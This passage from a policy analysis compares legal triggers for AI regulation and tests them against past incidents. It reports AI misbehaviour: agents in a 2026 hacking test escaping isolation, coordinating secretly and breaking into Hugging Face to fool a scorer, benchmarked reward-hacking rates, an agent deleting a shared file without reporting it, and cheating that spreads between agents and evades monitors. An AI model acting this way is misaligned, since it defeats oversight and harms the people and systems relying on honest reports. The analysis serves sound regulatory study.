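| Capability and role | 18 | 32 | about 6 | 74% |
| Capability or role | 42 | 8 | about 184 | 19% |

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with a rule based on capability alone, an "or" rule catches 12 more dangerous systems but burdens about 144 more harmless ones, so it is worth adopting if missing a dangerous system is more than 12 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. An "and" rule spares about 34 harmless systems but misses 12 more dangerous ones, so it makes sense only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. A legislature worried about pandemics should therefore lean towards "or", at least for cheap duties such as reporting. Expensive duties make each false alarm worse, which strengthens the case for "and".

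Real tests are unlikely to be independent. A capability test is meant to catch systems like the question-answering model (B), while a role test is meant to catch systems like the lending formula (A), so they may catch mostly different dangers. If only 10 dangerous systems met both tests, an "or" rule would catch all 50 and an "and" rule would miss 40. But if both tests caught the same 30, an "or" rule would catch no more than either test alone.

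A law that applies when any one of several triggers is met can also impose fewer unnecessary duties by attaching different duties to each trigger. The EU AI Act does this to some extent. The provider of a CV-sorting tool has to provide for human oversight, but it has to protect a model from theft only if it also develops a frontier model.

### Scores with several features

Some proposals combine more than two features. Toh and Jain sort systems into three tiers that determine who may use a system and on what terms. They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. A system goes in the highest tier it reaches on any of these, so a developer can't lower the tier of a powerful model by calling it educational.

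This scheme handles the shopping agent (C) badly. Its model is modest, but Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in the top tier, which they reserve for vetted organisations. A consumer who wanted help buying shoes would presumably not qualify. Rating systems on more features also produces more false alarms. If each of four ratings wrongly put 5% of harmless systems in the top tier, and the errors were independent, about 19% would end up there (1 − 0.95^4).

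*The CASX Framework* (Smith and Leiss, 2026) uses capability, autonomy, scale and access. Scale covers the number of users or copies and the computing resources involved. Access means connections to things like financial networks, critical infrastructure and robots. Access is a useful addition because an agent connected to the controls of a power station can do much more harm than the same agent with a calculator.

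Their companion page, *What Should Governments Do?*, proposes that oversight apply automatically once these factors cross set thresholds. It compares this with the EU's Seveso III Directive, which bases duties on the quantity of hazardous substances at a site. But autonomy and access have no unit of measurement comparable to the weight of a chemical.

A score that averages several features also needs weights. The ratings below, from 1 to 5, are invented:

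| System | Capability | Autonomy | Scale | Access | Average, equal weights | Average, capability counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering model (B) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Shopping agent (C) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The weights matter as much as the choice of features. If a law covered every system scoring above 3.25, it would cover only the shopping agent under equal weights, but only the question-answering model if capability were counted three times.

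Neither proposal has much evidence for where it draws its lines. Smith and Leiss give OpenAI's o3 five stars for capability and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 with a developer kit five stars for autonomy, but don't explain how to weigh capability against autonomy. Developers have released much more capable models since o3, and their scale can't separate these models because o3 already has full marks. Toh and Jain describe the curves in one of their diagrams as "illustrative, not measured". The experiment on Llama 2 supports their caution about publishing powerful models, but it doesn't show where one tier should end and the next begin.

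A lender can fit the weights in a credit score to past loans because it knows which borrowers repaid. To weight the features of AI systems the same way, a regulator would need records of many systems, including harmless ones, showing each system's features and what happened when people used it. California must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents from January 2027, but these will be anonymous and aggregated, so researchers may not be able to connect an incident with a system's features. Catastrophes will hopefully remain too rare to provide enough cases, so any weights for those risks will rest on judgment, and a legislature that admits this can at least explain its choice.

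### Registering models and agents

Registration is a way to collect some of the missing information. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes separate registers for frontier models and for autonomous agents.

In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues first suggested that developers tell the government, in confidence, how large a frontier model is, what data they used, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. Developers wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The three set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government's knowledge ended there. They didn't claim that danger began at that level. Setting the threshold therefore doesn't require evidence about which models are harmful, and a crude threshold is acceptable if it triggers only disclosure.

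But Hadfield would also penalise commercial buyers who failed to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work. The government could then stop sales of a model by suspending its registration. This power goes much further than collecting information, and its effect could resemble that of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026. A statute would need to set out the grounds for suspension and a right of appeal.

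The register of agents, by contrast, would identify who answers for an agent's actions. If a shopping agent ordered 100 washing machines and its owner disappeared, the shop could look up a person or company to sue. Hadfield compares this to company registration, which gives the public a name and address for legal papers. The register would help with the anonymous owner who pays in cryptocurrency if shops refused to deal with unregistered agents. Hadfield thinks agents may eventually need to sue and be sued themselves, backed by their own assets or insurance. The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would currently prevent this.

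States have begun by requiring companies to register. New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement every two years naming their main owners and contacts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed, and can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois also requires registration.

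A register of agents would be harder to run. A company can start a thousand copies of an agent and delete them a few hours later, so the law would have to specify whether they count as one entry or a thousand. If the register also recorded each agent's purpose, an entry could be out of date the next day, because the owner can give a general-purpose agent a new job by typing a sentence.

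## General-purpose agents whose role is not fixed in advance

Rules based on legal role have a timing problem when a user can give an agent a new job by typing a sentence, because a company can prepare for a role only if it knows about it beforehand. Suppose an insurance broker in Dublin rents an AI agent that can search the web, read and send email, edit files and agree contracts up to a spending limit. Its provider advertises it for "whatever your office needs".

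### One agent's working day

Suppose the office manager at a broker tells a general-purpose agent to pick the best five of 80 applicants for a receptionist's job. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, ranking applicants is a high-risk use even if the manager makes the final choice, because a shortlist influences who gets the job. If the agent also sends the rejections itself, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions may apply too. The manager knew the agent's role in advance, having assigned it. The provider didn't know that this broker was hiring, but could easily foresee that some customers would use an office agent this way.

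At eleven, the manager asks the agent to cut the cost of the printer contract by 10%. The agent negotiates with the current supplier, asks two rival companies for quotes, and finds a self-employed technician who might do the work. Contract law will bind the broker to whatever the agent agrees to. The high-risk rules mostly don't apply, because the draft excludes systems intended to evaluate tender offers, even if they could in theory assess a sole trader's offer. But the exclusion ends if the system in effect evaluates the person instead of the offer. If the agent reads the technician's reviews and rejects her as unreliable, it arguably falls into the same category as CV screening, even though the manager asked only for a lower price and didn't know the agent would judge anyone.

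At three, a customer emails to ask when her state pension starts and whether she should move her personal pension. Neither the broker nor the provider knew the topic until her message arrived. Explaining the state pension is not a high-risk use here, because the category for public benefits covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. The draft treats some personal pensions as health and life insurance, but that category covers only risk assessment and pricing. The agent could therefore explain how her personal pension works without falling into that category, but setting a premium for her might be a high-risk use. If it recommends particular investments, EU rules on investment advice may also apply.

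The difference between exempt and high-risk software can be small. In one example from the draft, software that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a human recruiter is exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk. A manager who types "write an advert for a receptionist" may not notice whether the agent is choosing the qualifications.

### The EU judges an agent by how its provider presents it

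Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April 2026 that the AI Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems and that officials were still assessing their risks, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The draft guidelines, published a month later, contain a default rule for such systems.

Under the draft, the provider has to classify a system before putting it on the market, and a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it. If the provider's materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The Dublin broker's agent would therefore be high-risk before it read any CVs, and it would still be high-risk at a firm that never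 hired anyone.

A disclaimer alone doesn't take an agent out of the high-risk category. If the terms of service forbid use in hiring but the website shows a manager using the agent to rank candidates, the agent is still high-risk. The provider could avoid the category by selling a scheduling and invoicing assistant and describing it that way in every contract, manual and advertisement.

A company that sells a general-purpose agent platform can either restrict its uses, both by contract and in the software, or design it for the strictest rules it can foresee applying. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this choice a "classification dilemma" in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. If 300 of a provider's 10,000 customers want to screen job applicants, for example, the provider must either prohibit that use or design the platform for the rules that apply to it and probably spread the cost over all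 its customers.

Under the draft's chapter on credit scoring, a system with several purposes has to meet the high-risk requirements only for its high-risk purpose. If the Commission took the same approach to office agents, the provider would have to test how the agent ranks job applicants but not how it negotiates printer prices. An agent sold for general use would still need tests for many listed high-risk uses, from grading exams to assessing benefit claims.

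Agents also make it harder to say where one system ends. The office agent might rank the applicants and then use a separate tool to book interviews. The draft exempts interview scheduling by itself. But it also has a rule against splitting a system into modules, so the scheduling tool loses its exemption if it and the ranking together shape a listed decision.

The draft is inconsistent about how far this goes. One passage denies the exemption to any part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", apparently even if the part doesn't influence decisions about people. Another keeps it for procedural functions that are separable from the high-risk system. Under the stricter passage, a simple calendar tool could become high-risk just because an agent uses it in recruitment.

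### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose the provider sells only a scheduling and invoicing assistant, but the broker uses it to rank applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. It also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

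The broker could therefore have to run a risk management process and write technical documentation for software it can't inspect. A company that modifies a general-purpose model can apply the one-third compute test, but changing an agent's purpose might take only one typed sentence. It isn't clear that a single instruction counts as such a change, and in May the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

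The rule gives the duties to the company that knows the agent's role, which makes sense for a large bank with its own engineers but not for a forty-person broker that knows the role equally well and can't carry out the duties. Nannini and colleagues point out that the original provider must still define the intended purpose and assess foreseeable misuse, and that a supplier may have to assist the new provider. Article 25 fits the printer contract worst, because the agent began judging a person on its own, without the manager changing its purpose.

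### Whether capability decides the matter after all

Under the draft, the default applies in particular where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". This brings capability into a part of the Act that otherwise depends mainly on purpose.

Two agents might both be sold for "whatever your office needs", although one can only sort email and the other can also open attachments and compare CVs. The case for calling the second high-risk is much stronger. A software update that let the first agent open attachments could weaken its provider's argument against a high-risk classification, even if the marketing stayed the same.

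Capability alone still doesn't settle the question, because the stronger agent would not be high-risk if its provider consistently sold it for invoicing. The relevant capability is also breadth rather than skill. A cheap model can rank 80 CVs, and if it ranks them badly, it may harm applicants more than a frontier model would. A compute threshold or a hacking test would not identify such a model. In effect, an agent's abilities determine which uses its provider needs to exclude, and the provider's materials determine whether it has excluded them.

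A provider could challenge this in court. The Act distinguishes the intended purpose, which the provider specifies, from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition outside that purpose. The draft counts some foreseeable uses as intended because the provider did not exclude them. That seems a fair way to treat a company that profits from selling an agent for everything, but it stretches the meaning of "intended", and the guidelines aren't binding.

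### Goals, methods and scattered knowledge

The printer contract is harder to deal with than the job applications because the agent's role came from the method it chose. In Reed and colleagues' terms, the manager had goal autonomy and the agent had solution autonomy. Anyone can see that "Find me a receptionist" involves hiring, but no one can tell from "Spend less on printers" whether the agent will end up judging a person. The agent can also recruit other AI systems to help, and the manager knows even less about their methods.

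Reed and colleagues explain why the other companies involved can't fill this gap. The model's developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The firm that turns the model into an office agent knows roughly who its customers are, but it may not know everything the developer found. The broker knows what it wants done but not where the agent tends to fail. Companies keep some of this knowledge confidential, and nobody knows about some risks in advance because they appear only when the parts work together. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to share documentation, but that documentation is necessarily generic. A developer can describe bias in its training data, but it probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

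Regulators often deal with problems they didn't foresee by reviewing failures afterwards. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents. If an inspector asks the agent why it rejected the technician, the agent will give a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the real cause. One failure also reveals little about what the agent will do next time, so inspectors can't easily turn it into advice for other firms. Companies also have a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring produces evidence against them and without it they can plead ignorance.

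Some role-based rules avoid the problem by requiring a result instead of reasonable care. The GDPR makes a company responsible for how it handles personal data, whatever software it chooses. Reed and colleagues cite the case of Clearview AI, which the French, British, Italian and Greek authorities held responsible for software that had collected more than three billion facial images. But regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for an isolated failure at a company with good controls. According to Reed and colleagues, the standard in practice is therefore closer to due diligence, which again depends on what the company could have known.

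### Remedies along the supply chain

Reed and colleagues would extend regulation to the companies that supply AI. A regulator can do this indirectly by telling firms what to demand in their contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires financial firms that outsource IT to secure information and audit access from their suppliers. A government can also regulate important suppliers directly. Since 2025, the UK Treasury has been able to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and these must assess themselves every year and test how they would cope with a crisis. Neither approach would help the Dublin broker much if its provider refused to share information, because a small customer has little bargaining power.

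Reed and colleagues also suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation, much as British law requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A court could ask whether a competent recruiter would have ranked the 80 applicants that way. But this comparison misses the effect of scale. One recruiter's prejudice affects one employer's applicants, while thousands of employers might use the same agent and all reject the same person. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may come to behave alike.

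Researchers funded by Microsoft want overseers to monitor an agent while it works, with live access to its logs and possibly the authority to suspend it. They think only automated systems could do this properly. The FCA's Mills Review (2026) recommended that the regulator develop AI agents for supervision. Someone would then have to test the supervising agents, which may share the weaknesses of the ones they watch. Several of the researchers' proposed remedies would add to the duties of large AI suppliers, including Microsoft itself.

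### Behaviour that drifts

An agent can also change after its provider has tested it for a known role. Nannini and colleagues call this "runtime behavioral drift". For example, if the broker hires three former hotel workers in a row, the agent may remember this and begin to rank hotel workers higher. It then assesses applicants differently, even though nobody has edited the software.

It is legally difficult to separate adaptation that the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification", which can bring new duties under the Act. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Their conclusion rests on legal argument rather than experiment. The provider could still record every change to the agent's memory, or clear the memory each night and accept a less useful product.

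Drift weakens the other triggers too, since a capability test or an autonomy certificate from January may not describe the agent in June.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to first list every external action an agent can take, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects. They compare nine kinds of agent and find that most share the same basic design but are subject to very different legal requirements.

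### Duties before the work and duties during it

Supporters of role triggers can reply that the law can often apply even when no one knows the role in advance. Discrimination law applies when an employer rejects someone, and contract law when the parties agree. The duty attaches to the act, so it applies even if the agent was buying printers an hour earlier.

Supporters of capability or autonomy triggers can reply that some precautions come too late if they wait until the agent's role is known. Before the agent starts, a regulator can see that it is able to send email and spend money without approval. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft European cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email assistant that should be able to read messages but not send or delete them. A limit like that protects people whatever job the agent is given next.

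Both replies are right about different duties:

| Duty | When someone must act | Must they know the role by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can spend, send or delete | Before it starts | No |
| Set up logs of its actions | Before it starts | No |
| Let a rejected applicant ask for a human decision | After the rejection | Yes, but by then they can |
| Test its rankings for bias against disabled applicants | Before it ranks anyone | Yes |

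Bias testing is the hardest case because someone has to do it in advance, and it makes sense only for a known role. The EU's default rule requires the provider to assume what role the agent will fill. A provider could instead have the software block listed uses until it had tested the agent for them. Nannini and colleagues describe a system that could support this, in which each action inherits legal labels from the type of decision and business process it belongs to. The software would check these labels before letting the agent act.

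Such a block depends on recognising the task correctly. Suppose an office's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, 20 of which are high-risk, and the software stops 90% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the others. It would stop 18 high-risk tasks, miss two, and stop 49 harmless ones. Almost three-quarters of the warnings would be false, so staff would soon click through them. The software would probably recognise a folder of 80 CVs at nine o'clock, but it would be much more likely to miss the technician at eleven, because that task began as a request for cheaper printers.

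## Which trigger would have caught harms that have already happened

Supporters of each trigger believe that the feature they chose predicts harm. One partial check is to ask which rules would have applied in five past failures before anyone was hurt. In all five cases, a capability rule means one for models near the frontier of their day. An autonomy rule covers systems whose actions take effect without a person's approval, and a role rule covers functions that already carried legal duties.

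### Robodebt

From 2016 the Australian government used software to reclaim welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the software often had only a yearly figure from the tax office, which it spread evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average the yearly total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, treat that as income earned while on benefits, and demand repayment.

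Staff had previously checked such mismatches themselves. Under the new scheme, recipients had to disprove the figure, and notices rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

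Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average, a calculation too simple for any capability rule to cover. An autonomy rule would cover it, because the software could raise a debt without an official examining the case. A role rule would too, because reclaiming benefits changes what people legally owe. The EU AI Act lists reclaiming benefits as a high-risk use, but it might still not cover Robodebt, because people wrote the averaging rule themselves. It would not cover a handwritten lending formula for the same reason.

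Australian law also already required officials to use fortnightly income, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply. A new trigger would have added little unless it also brought in someone outside the department with the power to stop the scheme.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that traded shares for other firms' customers. In late July 2012 it began installing new trading software in stages, but a technician missed one of eight servers. When the software went live on 1 August, the old code left on that server began sending orders without stopping. According to the SEC, Knight received 212 customer orders and made about four million trades in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million and needed investors to rescue it within days.

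The code followed fixed instructions, so a capability rule would not have applied to it. An autonomy rule would have covered it, but requiring a person to approve each order would have ended this kind of trading. Requiring an automatic limit on the total value of orders would have been more useful.

Brokers with direct access to the stock exchanges already had that kind of duty. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required them to keep controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset limits, whatever software they used. Knight's controls were inadequate, and in 2013 it paid $12 million in the first case under the rule. The role trigger therefore covered the right company beforehand, but nobody checked the controls well enough to prevent the loss.

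### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

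An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

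Whether an autonomy rule would have covered Uber's car depends on the rule's wording. A rule based on what the software was designed to do would have covered it, because Uber meant the software to eventually drive without help. A rule that exempted any car with a supervising driver would not have, even though nobody was supervising in practice. Driving is also a legal role, but its duties fell on the operator, who could not change the software.

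A capability rule for frontier models would not have covered the car, which was dangerous because it lacked an ability. Legislators can also set a minimum capability, as Britain does by requiring a car to pass a self-driving test before it may drive itself.

### The deaths in the Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI let users talk at length with chatbots that played fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of such conversations. His mother sued that October, alleging that the company had designed the product to make children dependent on it and that it did not respond adequately when he mentioned suicide. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023, sued in 2025. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle these and other families' cases, so no court decided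 whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

All three triggers do badly here. The chatbots were fluent but not especially capable, and experts testing them for hacking or weapons skills would have found nothing. They only produced text, so there was no action for anyone to approve. The law had attached no duties to the role of companion, although the Florida complaint alleged that some characters presented themselves as licensed therapists.

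The maker of a product does have legal duties, and in 2025 a federal judge let the mother's product liability claims proceed. Those duties can lead to compensation, but they did not require anyone to inspect the chatbots before children used them. California then created a category for companion chatbots, covering systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Since January 2026, their operators have needed a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Legislators can create a new role like this once they recognise the danger, but in this case they recognised it only after several deaths.

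### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

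METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The investigation's scope, agreed with OpenAI, excluded the full extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.

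The break-in is the clearest case for a capability trigger, because a weak model could not have carried it out. But a rule triggered by the results of a hacking test would have applied too late, since the break-in happened during such a test. A compute threshold could have applied earlier, if the law covered models used only inside the company. A duty that began at release would not have helped, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

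California's SB 53 covers some risks from internal use. The law had been in force for six months and almost certainly applied to OpenAI, given the company's size, but its safety-framework duties did not prevent the break-in.

An autonomy rule would also have applied if it covered testing. OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". But the intended setup gave them no internet access and no way to contact one another, so an inspector who looked only at that setup would have underestimated their autonomy, as in Tempe.

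The agents had no legal role, because they were working for no client and making no decisions about anyone. California's attorney general still sued OpenAI in November, calling the company a "public nuisance" under state law, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Nuisance law doesn't require a definition of AI, but the state did not use it until four months after the damage.

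### How the triggers compare

| Case | Scale of harm | Capability | Autonomy | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | At least A$1.76 billion unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knight Capital | More than $460 million lost in 45 minutes | No | Yes | Yes; a rule was in force |
| Tempe crash | One death | No | Yes, if based on the design or on actual supervision | Only for the human operator |
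| Character.AI | Deaths of two teenagers; no court ruled on the cause | No | No | Only general product duties |
| Hugging Face | Servers compromised and limited private data taken | Yes | Yes, if it covered internal tests | No |

The technology in the Robodebt and Knight Capital cases was weak, but it was used in powerful positions. A government department could impose debts on hundreds of thousands of people, and a broker could send orders straight to the market, so simple errors became very expensive. The Hugging Face case involved strong technology with no legal role. The Tempe car used immature technology for a dangerous job, and Character.AI's chatbots strongly influenced some children but held no position that the law recognised.

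An autonomy trigger would have covered four of the five cases, though two of those depend on careful wording. A role trigger would clearly have covered two, and a capability trigger would have covered one. These counts aren't enough to rank the triggers, because the five cases include no harmless systems and so can't be used to test whether a trigger covers too much. A rule covering every system that acts without approval, for example, would also cover thermostats, spam filters and most industrial controls.

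Hindsight also makes the triggers look better than they are. An autonomy rule that covers internal tests is easy to write after one has gone wrong, but few legislators would have thought of it in June 2026.

The five cases were picked for their contrasts, and a different selection would change the results. If two more attacks by frontier models replaced Knight Capital and Tempe, a capability trigger would catch three of the five. Adding the airline chatbot that misled Jake Moffatt would favor a role trigger. Five cases can show that a trigger misses a certain kind of harm, but not how common that kind is.

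### Catastrophes that have not happened

A stronger reply from supporters of capability triggers is that a record of past harm cannot contain the disasters they most want to prevent. If the risk were the same each year, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26%, at 95% confidence (0.74^10 is about 0.05). The risk is probably not constant, because the models change. Records from 2016 come from a time when no model could have carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

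This reply justifies paying attention to capability before any damage is recorded. It does not establish how likely a catastrophe is, or that capability alone would be the best warning. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. They split each scenario into steps, such as an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover, and argue that evidence for one step does not support the whole chain.

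The break-in is evidence for some of the early steps, in that capable agents got past technical controls, cooperated without permission and damaged another company's systems. The later steps remain hypothetical because people detected the activity and stopped it. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that the danger from autonomous systems depends on a combination of capability, autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards. All five were present in July, after OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and the agents had gained access by themselves.

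### What incident databases can add

A larger collection of incidents would reduce the problem of hand-picked cases. The AI Incident Database, which researchers and volunteers compile largely from news reports, is the best known. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Part of the rise may come from more AI use or more press coverage. The count also ignores differences in scale, so Robodebt is one incident even though it affected about 433,000 people.

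Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers user complaints about AI agents. Its published set contains 3,607 reports from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and a report can have more than one type. The model labelled about 43% as "overeagerness", 17% as destructive actions and 7% as unauthorised access. It rated 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

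These sites attract programmers, so the collection is much better evidence about coding agents than about benefits offices. Someone rejected by a lender's formula is unlikely to report it on GitHub, and may not even know that software was involved. Nobody has verified the reports. There is also no record of how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and 3,607 mistakes would be alarming in 100,000 tasks but remarkably few in a billion.

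Neither collection can show which trigger tracks harm best. Each record would need to include the model's capability, the approvals required and the legal function of the work. The collections would also need comparable records of systems that caused no harm. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and developers seldom share agents' written reasoning, which investigators needed to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face.

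### The tendency to misbehave

The reasoning in those records suggests that capability, autonomy and legal role all leave out how an agent responds when a task seems impossible. Two agents with the same skills, permissions and job can differ in whether they ask for help or cheat. The tendency to cheat matters most when people give an agent freedom that it could abuse.

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly compares models on this and other hazards. Its 17 benchmarks use private test items so that developers cannot train their models on them. One measures reward hacking, which means satisfying a test or scorer without doing the job properly. That benchmark covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

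*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A capability test might count that as a success because the agent freed the space.

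| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Astra is among the most capable models in the world and cheated least on this test. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often. Capability is therefore a poor guide to how often a model cheats, and a rule that placed the heaviest duties on the most capable models would place them on Astra. Such a rule could still be justified, because a rare lapse by a very capable model may do more damage.

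The test easily separates Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7, but the gaps between neighbouring models are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so if the law set a limit of 5%, a regulator could not say with confidence whether the model was above or below it. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a regulator would want others to be able to repeat the results.

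A model that scores well on cheating may not behave well in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. The low cheating scores also come with a caveat for Astra, whose system card reported more signs that it recognised tests.

### Why a cheating rate is hard to write into law

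Other testers have found very different rates. MIRI's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. Anthropic's later models did far better on Gray Swan's tracker, but the tasks were different, so these figures can't be used to measure how much the models improved.

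Testers also have to catch the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and it describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A developer whose model hid its cheating well could get a better score than one whose model cheated openly.

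The tendency also depends on the task, so an agent that behaves well on tasks it can finish may not do so on one it can't. OpenAI reports that the test behind the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Other agents also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

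A score from agents working alone could badly understate how much they would misbehave in a large team. The tendency to misbehave, like autonomy, depends on both the model and the deployment. A regulator would have to test the arrangement a company planned to use, and repeat the test when the company changed it.

A rate also leaves out how often people use a model and how much damage each lapse does:

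expected harm = number of tasks × rate of misbehaviour × average harm per incident

At Gray Swan's rates, a model like Astra would cheat more times in total over 100,000 tasks (800) than Gemini 3.8 Flash would over 1,000 (628). The average harm from cheating depends on what the agent can do and what it can access. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI warned the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

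If misbehaviour were the only trigger, it would miss most of the five cases. Robodebt's software did what officials had designed it to do, and Knight's old code ran as written. A misbehaviour trigger might have helped with Character.AI, where none of the main triggers worked well. Gray Swan already tests for manipulative tactics and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Testing how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager would have assessed the danger much more directly than measuring its training compute.

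Legislators could use the rate to adjust duties that another trigger already imposes. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers might have to have a person approve large payments if the agent often cheats in realistic tests, but only do spot checks if it rarely does. This would give developers a reason to train their models to behave better, which a threshold based purely on capability does not.
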